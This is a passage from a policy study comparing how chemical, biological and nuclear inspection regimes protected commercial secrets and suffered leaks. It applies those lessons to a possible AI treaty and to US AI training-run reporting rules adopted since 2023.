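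Much of the public interest concerns the government's conduct, which officials can report without revealing a company's secrets, such as by publishing how many declarations arrived late or how many inspections found errors. Publishing totals is riskier when only a few companies train large models. If a country with two such companies publishes a total of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the company that used 5 × 10²⁶ can subtract its own use and learn that its competitor used 4 × 10²⁶.

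Outsiders also cannot tell from general figures whether a particular company told the truth. If a rule kept each compute figure secret until some time after the model's release, outsiders could check the figure later, and disclosure would harm the developer less.

### A newspaper asks about a training run

Suppose a company declares a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its data come from a public web crawl and two news archives licensed in confidence. A newspaper asks for the compute figure and the data sources. Recent AI reporting laws have their own secrecy clauses, but assume here that none applies.

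In the United States, the agency would start with Exemption 4. Under the Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide*, it would first check whether the company customarily keeps the information private. If the company has never published compute figures, the agency could probably withhold this one, provided it had promised secrecy and could foresee commercial harm. A company that had published the figures for its earlier models would have a weaker claim. The news archives would probably stay secret too, but the agency would have to release the name of the web crawl if the company had already disclosed it.

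The declaration may be confidential even if other governments have copies. The Department of Justice's guidance suggests this, drawing on a 1993 case about police informants in which the Supreme Court held that someone can speak in confidence while knowing that a limited group will learn what was said. The newspaper would have a stronger argument against confidentiality if those governments were free to publish the declaration.

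If a treaty-specific statute protected compute and data sources by name and cited Exemption 3, the agency could refuse both parts of the request without predicting any harm. If the statute also copied the national-interest exception, the newspaper could still ask the government to release the information on that ground. The company would then have to persuade officials that secrecy served more than its own business interests.

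In Britain, without a special law, the authority would probably rely on section 43 for both items, and might add section 27 if release could damage relations with other states. It would have to weigh the company's losses against the public interest. Authors' interest in knowing whether the company had used their work would strengthen the case for releasing the data sources. The compute figure might be easier to protect before the model's release than a year after. The authority could also consider section 41, which covers information supplied in confidence if releasing it would be an actionable breach of that confidence.

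A British treaty statute modelled on the 1996 Act would trigger section 44, so the authority could refuse both items without weighing the public interest. The newspaper might then ask how much electricity the run had used, if the authority held that figure. Britain's 2004 regulations on environmental information override statutory bans on disclosure, and energy use may count as environmental information. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, this run would take about 350 million chip-hours. If each chip and its cooling used one kilowatt, the run would use about 350 gigawatt-hours, and anyone who knew the chips' efficiency could calculate the compute from that figure. The regulations let an authority protect confidential commercial information, but only after weighing the public interest.

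If the European Commission held the declaration, it could refuse to release it under Article 4(2) unless an overriding public interest required disclosure. It could also refuse under Article 4(1) if publication would damage international relations, and then the newspaper's public-interest arguments would not count. An authority in a member state would apply that country's disclosure law instead, so the same declaration might be easier to obtain in one member state than in another.

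An EU law implementing the treaty could include its own restrictions on access. In cases about state aid in 2010 and mergers in 2012, the Court of Justice accepted that such restrictions allow the Commission to presume that releasing a whole class of documents would cause harm. A newspaper requesting a declaration could try to show that the presumption did not apply to it, or that an overriding public interest required its release. The newspaper could also send the same request to other governments that had received the declaration through the secretariat. In Britain, section 27 of the Freedom of Information Act protects confidential information from another state, but the authority would still have to weigh the public interest unless the treaty statute also prohibited disclosure of foreign declarations.

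## Inspecting biotechnology and nuclear research, 1995 to 2001

While Congress was writing secrecy rules for chemical declarations, diplomats were trying to open two more kinds of commercial site to inspection. Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) were negotiating a protocol in Geneva that would have subjected drug and biotechnology companies to declarations and visits. The IAEA's members were meeting in Vienna to negotiate an Additional Protocol that would extend their safeguards agreements to research that used no nuclear material. The IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997, but the BWC talks collapsed in 2001.

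### The draft biological protocol

The BWC bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no system of inspections. Ward (2004) writes in *The BWC Protocol* that revelations about the Iraqi and Soviet weapons programmes and the new chemical weapons treaty persuaded governments to strengthen the BWC. A negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group began work in 1995.

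*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) describes the protocol's main elements. Each year, states would declare "dual-capable" facilities, which could serve either weapons or peaceful purposes. If a state presented evidence of a violation, an executive council would vote on whether to investigate. Inspectors would also make transparency visits to declared sites and clarification visits to settle questions about a declaration, neither of which required suspicion of a violation. Governments disagreed about the purpose of transparency visits. According to Ward, the European Union wanted to check the accuracy of declarations, while the United States came to accept random visits only as a way of making biological work more open.

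*Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces the confidentiality provisions as they stood in early 2000. The drafters had taken most of them from the chemical treaty, including the state's right to classify its own information, the circulation of declarations to all members and a commission for disputes. Some provisions were stricter than the chemical treaty's. Staff would sign secrecy agreements with no end date, and a state could refuse to let a particular headquarters employee see information about its territory. The organisation would record each access to a confidential file and keep the record for 10 years.

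Only a few passages were still in dispute, but one mattered a good deal to firms. Members would also receive reports on visits, and negotiators had not agreed whether the secretariat must first remove confidential information.

### What the drug companies wanted

The paper by Klotz and colleagues was a joint statement by members of two committees. One belonged to the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main American drug industry association, and the other to the Federation of American Scientists, which favoured a strong protocol. Both groups supported declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but they disagreed about visits to sites not suspected of violations. The scientists considered these visits essential, while PhRMA did not think they were worth the risk to proprietary information and to the reputation of the companies visited.

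According to an American bill of November 1999, a single strain of bacterium could represent a large share of a company's investment, and losing one during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Unlike most secrets, a strain reproduces, so someone who leaves a factory with a few living cells can grow as many more as they like without understanding how the company developed them.

The two groups agreed on conditions they wanted in American law. Site managers, not government officials, would decide what inspectors could see. A company would have to approve any declaration about its plant before the government submitted it, and could comment on proposed inspectors. A secrecy agreement modelled on commercial contracts would bind everyone taking part in a visit.

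These conditions would have given firms, including any that were hiding something, much more control over inspections than they have under the chemical treaty, where the state makes such decisions. The groups suggested having a procedure for disputes over declarations in place before the first declarations were due, but a violator could still use it to stall.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the chairman's compromise text, even with changes. Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the full speech, as released by the State Department's information service.

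Mahley mainly argued that visits would not catch a state that cheated. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and the list changed often. States would therefore declare a rather arbitrary selection, and inspectors would visit a sample of it. Suppose a country has 10,000 capable sites, declares 200 and receives five visits a year. Each declared site has a one in 40 chance of a visit in any year, but a cheating state would use one of the other 9,800. The US government had also considered the most intrusive visits physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

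Mahley then described how inspections could harm companies. A plant's capacity could reveal the size of its market and its likely profits, and the ordinary layout of its equipment could show how it achieved a high output. Mahley accepted that the draft allowed firms to restrict what inspectors saw. But firms would have to use that right extensively to protect such everyday information, and a competitor or hostile government could then present the restrictions as a sign of guilt. A firm might lose business before it could clear its name.

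The United States government faced a similar problem with its own biodefence programme, the most extensive that any participant had described. Declaring all of it would expose sensitive work, but exemptions wide enough to protect that work would also let a country hide a weapons programme.

Mahley's remaining objections concerned the terms for Senate approval and other delegations' trade demands. Some of them wanted to abolish the Australia Group, an informal group of supplier countries that coordinate export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. One delegation had also asked to delete every reference to confidential proprietary information, calling it "the concern of only a few advanced countries". The members of a large AI treaty could divide in the same way, since few countries have frontier developers to protect.

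### How much commercial secrecy mattered

Concern for business secrets contributed to the rejection but probably did not decide it. PhRMA had already accepted declarations and investigations, so if its objection had been the only obstacle, the United States could have asked for a protocol without routine visits. Mahley said instead that no modification would make the mechanisms work. The United States had accepted a comparable risk to its firms in the chemical treaty because it expected more from those inspections. Once officials believed that visits would detect almost nothing, even a small commercial risk was a reason to oppose the visits.

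The effect of biodefence is harder to separate from that of doubts about detection, because the American government had reason to emphasise whichever objection sounded less self-interested. The speech gave biodefence its own section and called the risk from full declarations "truly unbearable", stronger language than it used about companies.

Ward, deputy head of the US delegation until February 2001, argues that the talks would have failed anyway, and his explanation barely involves commercial secrecy. Russia wanted the protocol to specify quantities of pathogens that a state could hold without suspicion, which Ward believes would have sheltered illegal work. Iran said there would be no protocol unless members resolved the dispute over export controls. On 4 May 2001 a group including China, Pakistan and Iran called for a return to the earlier draft, with its many unresolved passages. US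 officials had also argued among themselves from 1995 to 2000 over whether the chemical treaty was a suitable model at all.

Ward had an interest in defending the American delegation, and others judged the prospects differently. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, estimated that some fifty countries, nearly all the participants, supported concluding the negotiations. But it also reported a suspicion that some had endorsed the text to score political points because they expected the United States to reject it. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the American decision a "huge mistake". The chemical treaty negotiations had also reached their final stage with major disputes unresolved, and a chairman's text had settled most of them. Nobody can know whether the Composite Protocol would have done the same, but several other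 governments could also have blocked it.

### Declaring nuclear research

The nuclear negotiators were responding to the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. According to the IAEA, the protocol's main aim was to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. Research could give early warning of undeclared activities, because a team can design and test centrifuge parts long before it needs uranium.

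The first draft of the protocol would have required states to declare all the research they knew of that related to the nuclear fuel cycle (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*). Germany objected that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and paid for this research, and that most of it needed no licence. Japan added that a government could not guarantee the accuracy of what companies told it. Belgium suggested making the duty subject to national law, but the secretariat replied that a state could then pass laws that emptied the protocol of content.

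The negotiators settled on different duties for public and private work.

| Activity | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| Research without nuclear material that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others do on its behalf | Declare its location and give a general description |
| Private research on enrichment, reprocessing or the treatment of certain radioactive wastes | Make "every reasonable effort" to provide the same information |
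| Other private research without nuclear material | Nothing under these provisions |
| Plans for the fuel cycle over the next 10 years, including research | Declare them in general terms once the authorities have approved them |

Most speakers, including the United States, opposed a weaker duty to declare private research, and Mexico later warned that the phrase "every reasonable effort" could create loopholes. The chairman kept the phrase on the understanding that it meant a very serious effort. Declarations under the protocol cover the subject and location of private research but not designs or results. This limits what a competitor could learn from a leak, although the news that a company is working on a new enrichment method could be valuable.

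### Managed access under Article 7

The protocol also gave inspectors "complementary access" to places the old system did not cover, normally on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already on a nuclear site can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. In field trials, inspectors obtained this kind of access within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases.

Article 7 lets a state request managed access, in which it restricts what inspectors see. The state may do this to stop the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information". Germany wanted to add classified information to this list, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then label whatever it liked as classified. The committee left out both classified information and a proposed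 exception for national security.

Under the article, the state decides what is commercially sensitive, but the arrangements must still allow the agency to obtain credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The negotiating record shows that the agency decides what work that assurance requires.

Suppose a company is developing centrifuge bearings in a workshop that has never held uranium. Its government could have the company cover the bearings and lock away the drawings while inspectors wiped surfaces for traces of uranium. If the inspectors also needed to look inside a sealed cabinet, the government could not refuse merely because the contents were valuable. It would have to satisfy them another way, such as by showing the inside with the sensitive parts masked.

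### The secrecy regime under Article 15

Japan pointed out that the chemical treaty had an annex on confidentiality and asked for something comparable. The secretariat wanted the protocol to include a clear duty to protect confidential information but leave out the detailed procedures, because it expected to keep improving them. Article 15 therefore obliges the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, with rules on handling information, employing staff and dealing with breaches. The Board approves and periodically reviews the regime, which also covers information the agency obtains under older safeguards agreements.

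Several stronger proposals did not make it into the article. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by agency staff as a violation of its own law. Spain asked for a clause on the agency's responsibility if it failed to keep a secret, and South Korea proposed an independent commission to monitor the rules. The biological draft still had more specific guarantees than the nuclear protocol, so detailed secrecy clauses do not explain why the protocol succeeded and the draft failed.

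### Different rules for reaching agreement

Some of the difference comes from how the two groups made decisions. The Geneva talks required consensus, so any participant could block the result. In Vienna, six states asked to keep a paragraph on constitutional obligations and sovereignty, 17 asked to delete it, and the chairman ruled for deletion. A state that disliked the finished protocol could decline to conclude one. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, only 82 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force by 2007, a decade after the Board's approval.

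The nuclear-weapon states could also choose which of the new measures to accept, so the United States did not have to open its weapons laboratories. The biological protocol would have covered American biodefence sites on the same terms as other countries' sites. Like the biological protocol, an AI treaty between the leading powers would subject the states with the most valuable secrets to inspection.

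### Telling banned work from lawful work

Of the technological explanations, the similarity between banned and lawful work best fits the two outcomes. War on the Rocks draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who note that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Ward adds that a weapons programme may need only one room and could keep starter cultures instead of a stockpile. The BWC bans work according to its purpose, so an inspector who saw everything in a laboratory might still not know whether the work there was legal.

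Inspecting nuclear research is easier than inspecting biotechnology because a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and handling either tends to leave traces outside the machines that firms want to hide. Managed access can therefore protect a commercial secret without necessarily hiding a violation.

How much AI laboratories would have to reveal to inspectors depends largely on what a treaty bans. A limit on training compute restricts a quantity, and large clusters are fewer and easier to find than fermenters. A ban on training models for a particular purpose would be closer to the biological case, because the code for a permitted run and a forbidden one might be almost identical. Inspectors would then keep asking to see more of the data and training methods, possibly without ever reaching a firm conclusion. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prefer limits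 on quantities.

### What a visitor could take away

How much a visitor can learn from a site explains less about whether governments accepted inspections. An engineer can learn valuable secrets from a centrifuge or, as the Luling trial showed, from a chemical plant, yet governments accepted inspections in both the nuclear and chemical industries. Biotechnology differed in that a tiny sample could contain the entire product.

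Model weights share this property. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive in a visitor's pocket. The copy is exact and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the loss. Stolen weights could be running on rented chips within days, whereas a stolen strain is useful only to someone who can also grow it, purify the product and usually get a regulator's approval.

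A visitor who only walks through a data centre sees rows of similar machines and learns almost nothing about the model. An AI laboratory could therefore be more relaxed than a drug company about letting people into the building, provided they could not connect equipment to its computers or take storage devices out. Interviews with staff would be riskier than a tour.

### When industry joined the talks

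Chemical manufacturers had supported a chemical weapons treaty from 1978 and helped to write its inspection rules. The drug industry group PhRMA was advising governments on the biological weapons talks by 1998, but the joint conditions for American law appeared only in August 2000, less than a year before the talks collapsed. The think tank CSIS (2004) brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections of drug and biotechnology sites, but this was three years after the collapse, too late to improve the draft treaty.

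Early cooperation might have produced visits that the companies could accept, but it would not have ended the disputes with Russia and Iran. Early cooperation was not essential in the nuclear case either. In the record compiled by Rosenthal and colleagues, governments negotiate, and Germany and Japan argue on behalf of private firms. But the nuclear negotiators had the results of field trials before they settled the rules on access. An AI developer with a sympathetic government might likewise protect its main interests without joining the talks, but a trial inspection at a real laboratory would give both sides better evidence about what inspectors can learn.

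### Experience of inspection

Nuclear operators had received IAEA inspectors for decades when the Additional Protocol was negotiated, and Spain acknowledged in 1996 that the agency had never had a problem with confidentiality. Drug companies were also used to inspection, because regulators routinely check their factories, but they opposed visits under the biological protocol. Unlike a regulator's inspection, which helps a company sell its products, such a visit offered no commercial benefit and could start a rumour about weapons.

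Experience with government regulation affected how strict the nuclear duties were. States accepted firm duties for activities they already funded or controlled, but promised only "every reasonable effort" for private research, which most of them did not license. The same compromise would do more damage in an AI treaty because most frontier training is private. The weaker duty would apply to the activity the treaty was meant to cover, unless governments had first passed laws letting them demand the information.

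## Leaks and spying at treaty bodies, 1991 to 2026

The U.S. Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1993 that no member country or nuclear operator had ever complained that the IAEA had compromised their trade secrets. The Chemical Manufacturers Association concluded from the IAEA's experience that the future OPCW would probably be able to protect its members' data too. In 1996, Spain also acknowledged that the IAEA had never had a problem with confidentiality.

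The 1993 finding rests on a personal communication from Lawrence Scheinman, a safeguards specialist at Cornell University who sat on the study's advisory panel. He was well placed to hear of a public complaint, but a firm would normally have complained through its own government, which could have settled the matter quietly with the agency.

Several serious breaches at international inspection bodies have become public since then. The material known to be involved came mostly from weapons investigations and military communications, and no company is known to have complained in any of the cases below. An American firm's claim against the OPCW should appear in the president's reports to Congress, but other governments may have no duty to publish such claims.

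### Eavesdropping through the inspections in Iraq

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The commission had no intelligence service and depended on governments for inspectors, equipment and information.

In early 1999 American newspapers reported, citing officials, that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections as cover for intercepting Iraqi military communications. According to the Washington Post, technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had not told the commission. Richard Butler, its chairman, denied that UNSCOM had spied for any government. The same intercepted conversation could help an inspector find documents and help an air force choose targets, because the Iraqi units that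 protected Saddam Hussein also helped to hide weapons.

The reports concerned military secrets, but the same method could work against a company. The Office of Technology Assessment had described a similar danger in 1993. Some analysts feared that an instrument for testing chemical samples might contain a hidden memory chip. The instrument would display only whether treaty chemicals were present, while the chip recorded everything else in the sample to be read later. The office proposed that the OPCW certify each instrument, that the inspected state be allowed to check it, and that any lasting memory stay at the plant unless its managers agreed to release it.

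UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UN inspectors did not return until November 2002. The commission that replaced UNSCOM employed its inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments. It also accepted intelligence from governments but gave none in return. These changes reduced national control over the inspectors, though the commission still needed outside intelligence to decide where to look.

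### The Russian operation in The Hague

On 4 October 2018 the Dutch government disclosed that it had stopped a Russian operation against the OPCW six months earlier. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports on 10 April. They hired a car the next day and parked it beside the OPCW's headquarters on 13 April. The boot contained equipment for breaking into wifi networks and capturing users' login details, with an antenna hidden under a jacket.

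Dutch officers intervened that afternoon while the equipment was running, and escorted the men out of the country the same day. One of the laptops left behind contained research on a Swiss laboratory in Spiez that works for the OPCW, and the men had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April. According to the UK government's *Minister for Europe statement*, one of them had also tried to collect information in Malaysia about the investigation into the shooting down of flight MH17.

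At the time, the OPCW was examining the nerve agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in England. Dutch officials said it was unclear whether the operation was connected with that inquiry, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*. The official statements do not mention industrial declarations. But an intruder with a staff member's password might also have reached company data, depending on how well the OPCW separated its systems.

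The Dutch minister said that the intervention had prevented the hacking of OPCW systems, but that covers only one attempt. In a statement the same day, the OPCW (2018) said it had observed increased cyber activity since early that year and had taken measures against it. It did not say whether any intruder had succeeded. The Dutch caught this team partly because a foreign intelligence service helped them and partly because the Russians came in person, so they might not have caught an intruder working from Moscow.

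The day after the Dutch intervention, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read publicly from a confidential laboratory report for the Skripal investigation, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). Lavrov said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and suggested that BZ, rather than a Novichok nerve agent, had poisoned the Skripals. The OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample it had used to check the laboratories' work.

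It is unclear how Russia obtained the report, so the case could involve theft as well as misuse by a member state. Because Lavrov quoted the report selectively, the OPCW had to either leave his claim unanswered or explain more of its confidential work. An AI developer could face the same choice if a rival government quoted one alarming test result from the developer's declaration.

### The Douma documents

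A suspected chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus, in April 2018. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Around 13 May the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media published an internal OPCW study by Ian Henderson, an inspector. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed two gas cylinders at the scene by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them.

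According to Al-Bab, Brendan Whelan, a former inspector who had drafted much of the mission's first report, presented evidence under a pseudonym to an invited panel in Brussels in October 2019. WikiLeaks then published 10 documents over several weeks. Whelan's supporters said managers had suppressed findings that cast doubt on a chlorine attack. Al-Bab, which is highly critical of both inspectors, says the final report dealt with most of the supposedly suppressed material after further research.

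Investigators from outside the OPCW interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic evidence. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that both men had committed deliberate and serious breaches. According to the report, Henderson asked university professors to help with his study and gave them a USB drive that he claimed contained only open-source material. A forensic examination found documents and images on the drive that the OPCW had classified as Highly Protected. Henderson also sent the professors drafts from a personal email account and showed his study to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

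The need-to-know rule offered little protection here because the OPCW had assigned Henderson to inventory the Highly Protected information about the cylinders. The inquiry's description of the material mentions no commercial data. But an employee who could put those files on a portable drive could presumably have done the same with a company's process diagrams.

The report found that Whelan had discussed Highly Protected information with staff after his contract ended in August 2018. It did not find enough evidence that either man had sent Henderson's study to the website. Both denied sending it, according to Aaron Maté, a journalist at The Grayzone who shares their criticism of the OPCW. In letters to the Director-General, they asked why inspectors with long and impeccable records would suddenly "go rogue", and called for a scientific hearing. Henderson also said he was not a whistleblower,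 according to a summary of his statement circulated by the United Nations (2020).

The OPCW responded that all staff would have to take confidentiality training and confirm their obligations every year. It also began comparing its rules with those of six other international organisations. In April 2020, Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW sent written questions about the inquiry and asked for the answers to be made public.

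Whelan (2026) writes that the OPCW also barred him from working there again. He challenged his punishment at the International Labour Organisation's administrative tribunal, which hears staff disputes at the OPCW and other international bodies. In late 2025 the tribunal ordered the OPCW to withdraw its decision and pay damages. According to Al-Bab, it awarded him 20,000 euros of the 350,000 he had initially sought, because the OPCW had not followed due process. Whelan considers the ruling a vindication, but the tribunal did not decide who was right about Douma.

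The case would discourage a firm whose secret had leaked. After seven months of investigation, the OPCW still could not identify who had sent the study to the website, and the modest penalty it imposed on one former inspector was overturned on appeal. But making inspectors easier to punish would also be dangerous. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a state violating the treaty might invent allegations of espionage to intimidate honest inspectors.

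The two men said they wanted to correct a scientific finding, which is not the motive that commercial secrecy rules usually anticipate. Neither the inquiry nor their critics accused them of selling information. Maté (2026) reports in *‘Highly Protected’* that the OPCW objected even to Whelan's letters to its own Director-General because they contained Highly Protected information. If staff cannot safely raise such doubts inside the organisation, some may decide they have to go outside it.

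### IAEA documents in Iran

In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the mid-2000s and used them to prepare its answers to inspectors. The newspaper had seen papers from an archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018, which means much of the evidence came through one of Iran's adversaries.

The IAEA made its own accusation in a confidential report to member states on 31 May 2025. According to *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, a Reuters article carried by NDTV, the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran held highly confidential agency documents. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, called this "bad" and contrary to the spirit of cooperation. Neptune Prime quotes Grossi as saying that the matter dated back "a few years", so these may not have been the documents in the newspaper's report.

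The public accounts do not establish whether Iran obtained the files from an employee, by hacking or from another government. No public evidence shows that they contained a company's secrets. They would have been most useful to Iran in its dispute with the agency. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) criticises Iran for failing to give credible explanations for undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places. A government that knows what inspectors have found can avoid giving an explanation that their evidence would disprove. A developer that had broken an AI treaty could use stolen inspection notes in the same way.

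Reuters could report the accusation because it had seen the confidential document, so the IAEA's account of one breach had also leaked. In a similar leak in 2015, the Associated Press obtained a document about how Iran would collect samples at Parchin, a military site. Iran's ambassador told the IAEA to protect all confidential information, according to Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report*. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, said he had a legal duty to keep such arrangements confidential.

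Iran has also accused the IAEA of helping its enemies. In June 2025 an Iranian outlet published documents that it said came from Israel and claimed they showed Grossi was cooperating with the Israelis. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) says the documents did not appear to contain concrete evidence. Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, claimed that Israel had monitored the agency, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*.

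Grossi did accept that some of the information Iran said it had seized seemed to concern Soreq, an Israeli nuclear research centre, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. The agency inspects Soreq, but that does not show that the information came from the agency's files. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reproduces a note that Iran sent the agency on 3 June, but publishing a member's note does not mean that the agency accepts its claims.

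In September 2026 Iran claimed that earlier breaches of confidentiality at the IAEA had helped saboteurs attack nuclear plants under safeguards, according to *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), by Iran's state news agency, IRNA. The claim is possible, because the IAEA holds design information that a saboteur could use. But Israel's seizure of the archive shows that it had other ways to learn about Iranian sites, and an attack on an inspected plant does not reveal where the attackers got their information.

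### How much silence can prove

The lack of known commercial complaints is only limited evidence of safety, because the theft of a trade secret is hard to detect, and a company that does notice may stay silent to avoid alarming investors or drawing attention to the secret. Its government may also prefer to keep the matter private.

Suppose victims have a 10% chance of discovering a theft, and a quarter of those who discover one complain publicly. Each theft then has a 2.5% chance of becoming known. The chance of hearing about none would be 78% after 10 thefts and 8% after 100. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why the absence of public complaints is stronger evidence against very frequent theft than against occasional theft.

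The Confidentiality Commission's record provides little evidence about leaks. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the commission's role but mentions no dispute that it has decided. If it has never decided one, the reason could be that no serious breach occurred or that no government wanted to bring a case on a company's behalf. The Douma dispute was between the OPCW and former employees, so Whelan took his case to the labour tribunal rather than the commission.

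People have probably had less reason to steal from the OPCW than they would from an AI secretariat. A broad range for a plant's annual output is worth little to most competitors, and even a firm that steals a complete chemical process may need years to build a plant. A rival AI developer might be able to test a stolen training method within days on computers it already owns. Buyers of stolen AI information would also be few and rich, and some would have help from their governments.

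Nuclear secrets are a better comparison, because a centrifuge design can be very valuable to a government seeking a bomb. The IAEA's reputation for protecting trade secrets therefore deserves some weight. But its inspectors do not see inside the centrifuges, so the agency has held far fewer secrets that could leak than the companies that own the machines. Its good record may be due as much to this limited access as to careful protection of its files.

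### Matching the safeguard to the route

These cases involve three routes, and the table suggests safeguards for each.

| Route | Example | What could help | What would do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by an insider | The Highly Protected files on Henderson's USB drive | Blocking portable drives, recording every copy, and giving staff a protected way to dispute findings | Stronger defences against outside hackers |
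| Hacking by a state | The GRU's attempt to enter the OPCW's wifi network | Keeping sensitive files on isolated computers or at the developer's own site | Secrecy agreements for staff |
| Misuse by a member state | The reported American eavesdropping in Iraq | Testing equipment that governments supply, and sending them less information | Encrypting files that the government is entitled to read |

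Some safeguards also interfere with verification. Isolated computers are harder to hack, but analysts using them have more trouble comparing declarations. Strict limits on who may see a file reduce the number of people who could leak it, but also the number of colleagues who could notice a mistaken or dishonest finding. That would matter in a dispute like the one over Douma, in which outsiders could not see all the evidence.

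Governments could make misuse easier to trace by putting a different hidden mark in each copy of a declaration. If a newspaper published the document, the secretariat could identify which government had received that copy. The mark would not help if an official read out a figure or described a training method to a company, and it would not prove whether the government had leaked its copy or lost it to a hacker.

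A new AI secretariat would find it especially hard to avoid borrowing staff and equipment from states, the arrangement that caused trouble in Iraq. Most people who can recognise an undeclared training run work for AI developers or their governments, and many of the instruments the secretariat needs do not yet exist. Borrowing would let it start work sooner, but the states with the most expertise to lend would also gain the most from a competitor's secrets.

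## Reporting on AI training to governments since 2023

Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, China and several American states have adopted rules under which AI companies report on their models, so a new AI secretariat would not be the first public body to hold developers' training records. A government implementing a treaty would probably adapt these reporting systems before building new ones.

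### The American reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful general-purpose models that could threaten security. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also collects chemical declarations, sent the companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, BIS proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made the reports quarterly.

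The rule would have covered any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and any cluster of fast-connected chips capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS a notice of such runs and clusters, including those it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover:

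- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses

BIS could add other questions about safety or national security. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds.

The government would have learned from the six-month forecast about runs that a quarterly report could miss. A cluster at the threshold might contain 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴, the cluster could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, well within one quarter.

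The secrecy clause for these reports is in the U.S. Code's *§ 4555. Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. If a company asks for confidential treatment, nobody may publish or disclose its information unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". This exception is narrower than the national-interest exception for chemical data, but the clause does not require officials to warn the company before a release. A wilful breach carries up to a year in prison, compared with five years for chemical declarations.

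The clause also does not state clearly who inside the government may use a report. Congress repealed a paragraph in 1992 that had barred officials from passing certain old price-control records to most other federal agencies, and the remaining text has no such bar. BIS also runs American export controls, so a developer's report would have gone to an office that could restrict the developer's sales abroad. BIS said the reports had a different purpose, which was to judge whether the defence industry would have enough safe and reliable models and whether the government should encourage their development.

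### What the trade groups asked for

CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce both asked BIS in comments on the proposed rule to state explicitly that the reports were exempt from Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests. The Defense Production Act's secrecy clause does not mention FOIA, so an agency or court might have had to decide whether the clause qualified under Exemption 3. Only Congress could have settled that in advance, but a sentence in the regulation could have served as the government's assurance of privacy under Exemption 4.

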